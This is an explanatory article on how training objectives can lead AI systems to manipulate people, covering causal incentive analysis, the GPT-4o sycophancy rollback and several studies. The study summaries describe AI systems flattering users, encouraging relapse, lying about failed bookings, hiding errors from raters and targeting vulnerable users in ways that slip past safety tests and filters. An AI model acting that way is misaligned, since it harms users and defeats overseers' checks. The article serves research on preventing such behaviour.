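# Preventing manipulation by AI systems through objective design and human oversight

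## What is manipulation by an AI system, and how can it be prevented?

Manipulation by an AI system is influence that changes what a person believes or does by bypassing or weakening that person's ability to reason about it. A chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for logging off may be manipulative. So may a recommender system (software that chooses which posts, videos or articles a user sees) that steers people into a long video series because they will find it hard to stop once they have put hours into it. Manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion, which is open influence through reasons and evidence that the person can examine.

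Developers often train AI systems on human responses, such as approval, clicks or watch time. Manipulation is one way to get those responses, so a system can learn to manipulate people even if nobody intended it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) covers only this unintended kind, as does most of the work on designing better objectives.

A safer training objective does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because the person in charge of the system wants it to manipulate people. For example, a political group might use a chatbot to spread extremist views. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) deals mainly with misuse, though it also notes that AI-generated content can manipulate people unintentionally and that much of the evidence is relevant to both problems.

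### How training rewards a system for human responses

A training objective is the quantity, usually a reward, that training adjusts a system to increase. Reinforcement learning is training in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. When a system learns from human feedback, the reward comes from people's ratings or from a second model that predicts them.

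The loop has no step that checks why a response scored well, so a system can earn high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. This is called reward hacking. Researchers at OpenAI reported an early case in 2017, in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object and its reward depended on evaluators. The robot fooled them by putting its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

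Sycophancy is the form of manipulation that most chatbot users have encountered. It means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the company's own diagnosis after the fact, and it does not report an experiment that isolates the new signal's effect.

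### Manipulation and its relatives

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist, and treats rational persuasion and manipulation as two forms of it. In its terms, an AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to influence someone by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to influence them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that probably damage the quality or independence of their decision. Because the definition of manipulation depends on likely effects, an evaluator can apply it to a text without first showing that the text manipulated a particular reader.

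Three other kinds of influence lie close by:

- Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues both class it as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator can also work entirely with truths. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can simply talk about recent crashes, all of them real.
- Coercion cuts a person's acceptable options down to one, typically with a threat. It leaves the victim's reasoning intact, and in fact relies on it, since giving in is the sensible thing to do.
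- Nudging changes how a choice is laid out without taking options away. A surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate is nudging the patient towards the operation.

People disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. Defenders of nudges point out that a surgeon has to state the figures in some form, so some influence on the patient is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies that a man on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to deliberately bump a rival for the same job out of the door. This seems to show that deliberate influence needs its own justification, but it leaves open which kinds of influence count as manipulation.

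Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. Some accounts describe it as bypassing reason. If "bypassing" means skipping deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then guilt trips and peer pressure do not count as manipulation. If it means any non-rational influence, then graphic warnings about smoking count, and so does dressing up for a job interview. A second group of accounts treats manipulation as trickery, which covers gaslighting but not nagging. A third treats it as pressure short of coercion, which covers nagging, although few of its proponents claim that it covers every case. Some philosophers have given up on necessary and sufficient conditions and instead describe a cluster of features, more of which are present in clear cases than in doubtful ones.

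Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who, in the same session, cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body.

### Four features of rival definitions

Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions of manipulation by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Most definitions use some of these features, all of which are hard to measure in an AI system.

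A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward during training. A recommender that is rewarded for engagement may have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. Analysts can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph of which variables affect which. They then check whether a path leads from the system's actions through the person to the reward (called an instrumental control incentive). Drawing the diagram takes judgement, since someone has to decide how to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences.

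An AI system with an incentive to manipulate people may not do so, because training may never discover the behaviour that would be rewarded. A language model can also pick up manipulative phrasing by imitating novels and internet text, even if it was never rewarded for influencing anyone. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and designers can change these incentives.

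Intent is harder to define because the word suggests a mind. Carroll and colleagues use it without implying one, and say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. A system that tries random actions early in training will occasionally do something manipulative, and it seems odd to class that with a strategy it follows regularly.

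Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose counting an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and rated it at least as good as any of them by its own model of the world. But nobody can simply read off a language model's internal model of the world. Kenton and colleagues suggest a more experimental test, which changes how the system's actions affect the world and checks whether its behaviour adapts. If it adapts so as to keep influencing a person, planning is a reasonable explanation.

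There is no consensus on any such test, and human behavior raises similar puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman whose extravagant gifts make her relatives feel guilty, though she never consciously means them to. For software, the same entry lists several ways to handle the problem, including dropping the intent requirement, saying that algorithms only do something "manipulation-like", and tracing the fault to a designer who did not take enough care. The choice matters little for objective design, because an objective that rewards exploiting people needs fixing whether or not anyone calls the result intended.

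Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. But some cases seem to fit neither category. A parent worn down by a teenager's nagging for a phone knows what is going on, does not assent, and still has other options. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) more cautiously describes covertness as common in manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

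Researchers could ask users whether they noticed the system's influence, but users may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead test how well users understand or predict the system's behaviour. They would then have to specify which gaps in users' knowledge matter, since a user may not know how the system ranks posts, how its developers trained it, or that a system is operating at all.

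A common way to assess harm is to compare how a person fares with how they would have fared otherwise, and nearly all the difficulty is in choosing that baseline. If the baseline is the person's starting point, every change counts as a harm, including learning something. It is better to estimate how the person would have changed without the system, but it is unclear what "without" means for a social media feed. It could mean posts in chronological order, posts in random order, a competitor's feed or no feed. Somebody also has to judge whether a given change, such as a shift in political opinion, was for the worse.

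Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, so that they don't have to judge which influence is manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the counterexample of software that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. Its whole purpose is to change what students believe, and the students may have asked for it.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Part of the dispute about harm comes from confusing two kinds that El-Sayed and colleagues separate: outcome harm, which comes from what the person ends up believing or doing, and process harm, which comes from how the person was influenced. On their account, rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, as when an assistant gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily and the person develops an eating disorder. Manipulation always does process harm, even when the decision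 turns out well, because it damages the person's control over that decision.

The philosopher Sarah Buss disputes the second claim. She argues that manipulation leaves its target able to choose, and that much of it is benign, with courtship as her best-known example. But few people defend the view that a benefit to the target removes every objection.

Developers can assess process harm before release by examining a system's messages, but they cannot examine consequences that have not happened yet. Outcomes also vary from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Law has tended to focus on outcomes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) uses propensity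 (how often a system uses manipulative tactics) as a proxy for process harm and efficacy (how often its influence changes what people believe or do) as a proxy for outcome harm.

### Three test cases

A news recommender that changes its readers' beliefs by showing them accurate and relevant stories is using rational persuasion. This is true even if it has an incentive to change their beliefs because informed readers come back more often. It is also true even though few readers know how it ranks stories, which makes it somewhat covert, and the change counts as harm when measured against the readers' starting point. Whether the recommender is manipulating readers depends on how their beliefs changed, which can't be determined from the size of the change. It would be manipulating them if it learned to pick true but unrepresentative stories, such as reports of plane crashes, because fear brings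 readers back.

The organ-donation default is nearly the reverse. Many more people register when a form presumes consent and objectors must opt out. Carroll and colleagues use this example but swap the opt-in and opt-out labels. The default works through inertia and the effort of changing it, so it is at least suspect on a process view. Judged by outcomes, it may save lives with little apparent harm to the person filling in the form. People who disagree about this case usually agree on those facts but differ over whether influence that bypasses deliberation needs justification when it does good.

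The officials who set the default chose it on purpose, so it is not unintended manipulation. But software could arrive at similar tricks on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries variations of an interface and keeps whichever produce more of some target behaviour. The algorithm could easily settle on features that people would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them.

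Some chatbots already on the market use emotional manipulation to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. A language model played the user in 1,200 conversations, chatting for a few turns before saying goodbye. In 37% of cases, the companion responded with one of six tactics, including guilt ("You're leaving already?") and hints that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect.

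Participants also rated these replies as more manipulative, which is a problem for definitions that require manipulation to be covert, because people can notice the tactic and still stay. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition fits this case better, because playing on guilt or curiosity when a user tries to leave degrades that decision whether or not the user notices. The audit cannot establish where the tactics came from. Several of the apps earn money from advertising or paid extras, so their makers gain from longer sessions, but the replies could be a designer's script, an imitation of human text or the product of a reward for engagement. A script would be deliberate manipulation, and would be a matter more for consumer law than for objective design.

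Unlike guilt trips, flattery may please the user. When OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o with a small number of users, the results seemed to show that they liked it. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test for this kind of manipulation and a risky thing to reward.

### Two lines of defence

The first defence is an objective that does not reward manipulation. Carroll and colleagues distinguish two ways to design one. Designers can remove the incentive to manipulate, by limiting the system to actions that do not affect people or by penalising influence heavily. They can instead hide the incentive, by optimising the system as though its outputs had no effect on certain parts of the user, such as moods or beliefs. With the incentive hidden, the system can still influence people, but its objective does not reward it for doing so.

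Either way, somebody has to decide which kinds of influence to prohibit, and the maths software example shows that prohibiting all of them would be wrong. Even with a sound objective, a model may have manipulative habits that it copied from its training text.

Human oversight is therefore the second line of defence. It relies on people who observe a system's behaviour and have the understanding and authority to correct or stop it. The GPT-4o episode tested both lines. The reward had gone wrong, and the review before release had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI weighed this against good automated evaluations and the favourable user trial, and released the update. It finished the rollout on a Friday and had seen by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began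 a full rollback on Monday.

Oversight worked, but only after release. Testers had doubts before the launch, but OpenAI went ahead. It has since said that it will treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch.

Objective design and human oversight are not fully independent, because the ratings that train a system and the reviews meant to catch its faults both rely on human judgement, which manipulation can distort. A model that has learned to win over its raters may win over its reviewers by the same means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an extreme version of this worry, in which manipulative content helps AI systems evade oversight and control.

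## Why can a training objective make manipulation pay?

A training objective gives an AI system an incentive to manipulate people when changing them is one way to raise the reward, even if the objective never mentions them. For example, a recommender's objective may award a point per click and have no term for users' tastes, but tastes affect clicks, so changing them can earn more points. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) points out that leaving something like a person's preferences out of the reward function does not protect it, because it interacts with the things that the reward does count.

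Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* argues that if reaching a system's goal involves any interaction with its users, the system has an incentive by default to optimise the users too. For example, a system that carries out instructions is more likely to succeed if its users give it easier ones. This seems right as a default, but it applies to nearly every useful system, so a designer also needs to know which parts of a person a particular objective puts at risk.

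### Causal influence diagrams

In a causal influence diagram, squares mark the system's decisions, diamonds mark its reward, and circles mark the other variables that matter, such as a user's mood. An arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides. Any other arrow means the variable it starts from directly affects the one it points to. The arrows cannot form a loop.

*Agent Incentives* (Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define the instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive over a variable only if it can affect the variable and the variable affects its reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why the definition requires that the system be able to affect the variable. Without that requirement, a chess program would have an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation,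 which would help the program but which it cannot bring about.

The exact definition relies on a hypothetical. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, describe it as giving the system two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable X, and the other affects the world in every other way. Suppose the system follows an optimal policy (a rule for choosing that earns the highest expected reward), and write E[U] for the reward it expects in a given situation. Now switch the copy that works through X to some other decision d, and leave the other copy alone. X takes the value it would have had under d, everything that depends on X adjusts, and the expected reward becomes E[U(X under d)]. The system has an instrumental control incentive over X if, whichever optimal policy it follows, there is a situation that can arise and a decision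 d for which

E[U(X under d)] ≠ E[U].

Designers rarely have the numbers needed to check this inequality, but the graphical test in *Agent Incentives* uses only the arrows in a diagram. A diagram with one decision allows an incentive over X exactly when a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forwards) runs from the decision, through X, to the reward.

If there is no such path, there is no incentive over X, whatever the numbers are. A path means only that some set of numbers would produce an incentive, and the real numbers may not. A designer can therefore use the test to rule out an incentive but not to prove that one exists. The test also doesn't distinguish manipulation from teaching, since the maths software has a path of this kind through its students' beliefs.

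### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A recommender shows a user one item at each of two steps and earns 1 point per click. It can show varied content, which the user clicks with probability 0.5, or narrow content, all of one kind, which the user clicks with probability 0.4. Once the user has seen narrow content, the probability that they click it rises to 0.9. The probability that they click varied content stays at 0.5.

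| First item | Second item | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Varied | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Varied | Narrow | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Narrow | Varied | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Narrow | Narrow | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 |

At the start the user prefers varied content, and a recommender that simply served this preference would earn 1.0. The best plan earns 1.3, by showing the user something they like less in order to change what they like. The path that makes this possible is:

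first item → user's taste → second click → reward

Applying the definition numerically leads to the same conclusion. The recommender's best plan has an expected reward of 1.3. Suppose both recommendations stay narrow, but the user's taste develops as it would have if the first item had been varied. The expected reward from the first click is still 0.4, but the reward from the second falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so the total is 0.8. The 0.5 difference is reward that the recommender gets only through the change in the user's taste.

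The diagram would look the same if narrow content raised the later probability only to 0.45, but the narrow plan would then earn 0.85, and the recommender would do best by leaving the user's taste alone. With these numbers, changing the user's taste earns more only if the later probability is above 0.6.

The reward is 1.3 however the user's taste changed, whether they discovered jazz or became hooked on outrage.

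Even when changing the user would increase its reward, a system may not learn to do it. Narrow content gets fewer clicks the first time, so a system that tries each kind once and sticks with the better one may settle on varied content and never find the 0.9. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons why a system might fail to pursue an incentive: too little data, too little training, too little capacity, or a training process that gets stuck on a good but suboptimal strategy. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular system has learned to exploit people, and researchers have run some on language models.

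### Longer horizons and cheaper influence

The incentive grows with the number of steps over which the system collects reward. In the first step, narrow content earns the invented recommender 0.1 of a click less than varied content, but it changes the user, so each later step earns 0.4 of a click more. Varied content is therefore best over a single step, while narrow content earns 0.3 of a click more over two steps and 8.5 clicks against 5.0 over ten.

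Carroll and colleagues make the same point about real platforms. No recommender can get a user addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could shift the user gradually. When they wrote in 2023, several large platforms seemed to be considering a move to long-term measures of engagement, partly to reduce clickbait. The move might well do that, but it would also reward slower kinds of influence, which are harder to detect.

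The incentive to manipulate also depends on how much reward a system must give up to influence someone. Suppose the user's taste changes only after they have seen narrow content four times. The recommender then gives up 0.4 of a click to change it, and narrow content earns more clicks overall only if the recommender has at least six steps. If no content could change the user's taste, the recommender would never gain by trying. Carroll and colleagues expect that systems with little effect on people will often have no incentive to change them, while systems that can influence people while giving up little reward often will.

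The same training objective can be fairly harmless for a weak system and risky for a more persuasive one. Measuring a model's persuasive power is therefore useful for choosing its objective, as well as for assessing the risk of deliberate misuse.

### Recommenders and hidden opinions

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applied this kind of analysis to recommenders for news and social media. In the usual design, the system's "state" (its summary of the situation) is largely a record of the user's recent clicks, its action is a recommendation, and its reward is a measure of engagement. In a diagram of only these variables, every path from a recommendation to the reward runs through the click record. This looks harmless because designers want the system to improve the click record.

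Kasirzadeh and Evans use a thought experiment to show that the diagram needs another variable for opinions that the click record does not capture. Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a platform, and each has clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records of both, but if it now recommends an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely to read it.

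That variable has an arrow to the next click. It also needs an arrow from earlier recommendations, since what people read can change what interests them. There is now a second kind of path:

recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → reward

A recommender system can have an incentive to influence its users' opinions even if it has no explicit model of them. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this influence user tampering, and they distinguish between a system being able to learn it and actually doing it. By their criterion, a system exploits user tampering if its learned policy ever makes different recommendations from the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This criterion is clear, but it is hard to see how anyone could apply it outside a simulation.

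They then built such a simulation, in which a recommender made 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. Whenever a user saw content from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on content from their own side. This rule was loosely based on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. The recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually lead to.

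For users with a political leaning, the recommender learned a three-phase strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them the opposing side's content, which they rarely clicked, and this polarised them. For the remaining half, it showed them their own side's content and got clicks. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because its recommendations had no useful effect on them. It used the same strategy on users whose profiles had not appeared in training.

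Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result is not evidence about how real people respond to opposing views. But it shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can learn a strategy that works by shifting people's opinions, without being instructed to. They chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The neural-network versions common in industry lack this guarantee and might have missed the strategy, so a real recommender could miss it too.

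A cruder baseline recommender, which chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best, earned rewards similar to those of the manipulative strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training still converged on the harmful strategy every time they repeated it. More hopefully, it could also mean that a designer who ruled out the harmful strategy would lose very little engagement.

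### The diagram for human feedback

For a chatbot that learns from human feedback, the important path is short:

answer → rater's beliefs → rating (reward)

*Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar diagram with the person's preferences in the middle. People have to read an answer before they can judge it, so the answer can change their state of mind, which affects their judgement. Under the graphical test, the system may therefore have an incentive to influence the rater.

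This path is difficult to remove because accurate answers also earn approval through it. A rater approves of a correct answer because they believe it is correct. If the rating did not depend on the rater's beliefs, it would carry no information about quality.

The incentive exists even in a single exchange. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user asks whether their business plan is sound. Raters approve of an accurate answer, which points out the plan's problems, with probability 0.6, and of a flattering answer with probability 0.8. If approval is worth 1 point, flattery averages 0.8 points and accuracy 0.6, so training makes flattery more likely. The system does not need to plan ahead or remember the user, and its influence on the user brings no later reward. Ward and colleagues say that the incentive is present in a single step, though the effect is stronger in longer interactions.

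Carroll and colleagues suggest that one-step incentives partly explain the spread of clickbait and angry posts on social media, since recommenders can learn that such posts get more engagement and rank them higher. Supply and demand probably explain some of it too. Still, companies have had to deliberately rank such content lower.

Whether flattery is rewarded more than accuracy also depends on the raters. If they approved of the flattering answer with probability 0.5 in the invented example, the diagram would not change, but the accurate answer would get the higher reward. The problem is therefore worst where raters are least able to tell good work from work that merely looks good.

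### Raters who see only part of the work

One reason raters go wrong is that they often see only part of what a system did, a problem that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. For example, a software assistant may do much of its work in the background and leave the user with only a log. Raters form a belief about what happened from what they see, and they tend to prefer whichever of two attempts they believe went better. Standard learning from human feedback treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything. Given enough comparisons, it maximises how good the work looks to the rater, which may differ from how good it is.

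Lang and colleagues measure the gap with two errors. Overestimation is the amount by which the work looks better than it is, and underestimation is the amount by which it looks worse. For any policy, on average:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

They then define two ways for training to fail, both relative to a policy that is truly optimal:

- Deceptive inflation means that overestimation goes up and so does apparent value. The system looks better partly because the rater is more mistaken about it.
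- Overjustification means that underestimation goes down but so does true value. The system gives the rater accurate information at too high a price, like a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem concerns cases where the policy that looks best to the rater is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best. In such cases, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly optimal policy, so overestimation minus underestimation must be larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The theorem assumes that the rater always sees the same thing for a given course of events. The same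 problems arise in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

In one simple example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards, and it can suppress error messages. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater does not know whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so the agent learns to hide its errors.

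In the other example, the agent must install NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation prints no message by default. A rater who suspects that the agent skipped the job will prefer a long, detailed log, even though they would rather not see it. Telling raters to be more suspicious is therefore not a general solution, because raters who are too suspicious can reward clutter, just as those who are not suspicious enough can reward hiding information. In simulations, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and the NumPy results matched the theory in all but four cases.

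Only deceptive inflation is a form of manipulation. Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, and the harm is wasted effort.

Most of the model's assumptions favor the raters. It assumes that they choose fairly rationally given what they believe, which Lang and colleagues call optimistic. It also leaves out systems that report their results directly to people, such as an AI asset manager that falsely tells a client that their investments are growing. Chatbots and software agents routinely report on their own work, so the problem is probably larger in practice than in the model. However, the raters in the model do not know what policy the system follows. A rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be misled, but nobody is in that position.

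A designer who knows what raters believe can correct for some of this. Lang and colleagues compared standard training with a version that had an exact model of the rater's beliefs, in four settings of the two examples. Standard training never produced the best policy. The version with the belief model produced it in three settings, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings were compatible with several reward functions, some of which would still reward an agent for hiding errors.

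### Choosing the variables and arrows

The main difficulty with causal influence diagrams is that the verdict depends on which variables and arrows someone chooses. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew two diagrams of the same recommender, and an analyst who used the one without hidden opinions would have cleared the recommender. Forgetting a variable tends to produce false reassurance. Working without a diagram does not avoid the problem, because the assumptions would then be unstated. Carey and colleagues cite an argument that nobody can infer incentives without making causal assumptions.

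Carroll and colleagues say that the right variables and arrows for a diagram of a particular training setup are often ambiguous or counterintuitive. A single circle for "the user" would nearly always lie on a path to the reward, so a designer would learn almost nothing from it. Separate circles for the user's knowledge, tastes and moods are more informative, but somebody has to justify every arrow between them. An AI system may also represent the world in terms that do not match human ones. Its plans might then influence people's beliefs without looking like plans to do so. Tools for examining a model's internals may eventually help, since researchers have found activity inside game-playing systems that tracks concepts such as the status of a flag.

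The graphical test also covers only one decision by one system. The two-step recommender makes two decisions, so the calculation above held the second one fixed. Everitt and colleagues describe this approach and an alternative, treating the whole policy as a single decision. Holding later decisions fixed can be unrealistic because a system would adapt them. Treating the policy as one decision hides which step the incentive belongs to, and it doesn't work with several agents.

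Training setups with several learning components can produce behaviour that the test misses. Everitt and colleagues give the example of actor-critic methods, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The score comes directly from the critic, so no path runs from the actor's action through the outside world to the score. But the critic has learned to predict real reward, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world.

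The same seems to apply to chatbots trained with a reward model, a second model that predicts people's ratings. While the chatbot is being trained, the reward model can score an answer that no person has read. A diagram of that step alone would link the answer to the score with no rater in between, so the test would show no incentive to influence anyone. But if flattery swayed the raters whose judgements trained the reward model, flattering answers will still score well. An analyst would find the problem only by including those raters in the diagram.

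## Has training produced manipulative systems in practice?

Training on human responses has produced manipulative chatbots in the laboratory, and in 2025 it seems to have helped produce a sycophantic chatbot that OpenAI withdrew. The laboratory evidence is clearest for training on simulated users who reward bad advice. It is weaker for ordinary training on raters' judgements, because the best-known experiment with real people had design flaws that probably exaggerated the effect.

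Before 2024, researchers had mostly tested finished models. Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that language models tend to confirm what users already believe, and gave some evidence that human feedback contributed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that it was still unclear how much of this sycophancy came from reinforcement learning and how much from the text the models first learned to imitate. They therefore trained a model on user feedback and compared its behaviour before and after training.

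### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs-ups

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up from users and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these examples, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

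The conversations covered 28 sub-environments, such as gambling or hotel reservations, in four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** Users described a temptation, such as drinking or theft, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage them and to stop mentioning the consequences. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was clever, and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.
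- **Booking.** The chatbot used a booking tool that always failed, and users could not see the error. They tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not tried, or to talk users out of the booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.
- **Advice on actions.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and often rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
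- **Politics.** Users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot was fairly sycophantic from the start, and it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

These manipulative behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it went on. This surprised Williams and colleagues because their simple method could only reinforce replies that the chatbot happened to produce, and the chatbot's safety training made the most highly rewarded replies less likely.

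The chatbot learned all of this in short conversations, with one turn in the therapy and politics settings and two in the other two settings. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the behaviour did not get significantly worse. They attribute this to their weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective.

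Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. In one case, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take a little to get through the week. The model reasoned that he needed his job and could keep it only by taking the drug, then told him to take it. The model had not written out its reasoning during training, so the training seems to have distorted that reasoning indirectly. Some of the reasoning looks like planning to manipulate the user, which might count as evidence of intent. However, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent.

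### Singling out the vulnerable

In the main experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is least realistic for therapy, where many people would presumably prefer a difficult truth to encouragement they know is bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of vulnerable users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and other users, who rewarded sound advice. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

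Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. This strategy earns the highest total reward because it gives each group the responses it rates highly. An auditor who samples conversations at random will therefore mostly see good ones.

The chatbot could learn to target vulnerable users without the word "gullible" in their profiles. In follow-up experiments, in which half the users were vulnerable, the researchers replaced the word with other cues. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original profiles. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

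In another version, vulnerable users had no distinguishing profiles and opened with the same messages as other users, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded during the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. It therefore identified many of the vulnerable users, but it also gave harmful replies to some users who would not have rewarded them.

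### Two safeguards that backfired

As their first safeguard, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The safeguards did, however, make the model look safer on standard tests. Two tests measured sycophancy by checking whether a model changes its answer or feedback when users reveal what they think, and a third measured toxic language. Training on exploitable feedback often had no effect on the scores, even when every user was vulnerable. When only 2% were vulnerable, the difference from the original model disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations largely intact, so a developer relying on these tests could have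 concluded that the safeguard had worked.

The tests missed a change that affected several kinds of conversation. This is a serious weakness, although they were not designed to catch it. They check for things like agreement with a wrong quiz answer, which is quite different from encouraging a person to relapse. Even so, the harmful habits carried over to sub-environments not used in training, and a model trained only on advice also lied about failed bookings.

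The second safeguard was a filter. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before training and removed those in which it judged the chatbot's behaviour harmful. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general question about whether the behaviour was harmful;
- a longer set of principles to judge by;
- a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off;
- a version that used rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them.

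Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking at all. Users would discover a false confirmation when they arrived at the hotel, but they may never know that anything failed if they were talked out of the trip.

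The filter had this effect because it removed obvious lies but left many subtle diversions in the training data. Those diversions still earned good ratings, so training reinforced them. The judge missed them even though it could see the failed tool calls and its instructions defined hiding an error from the user as deceptive.

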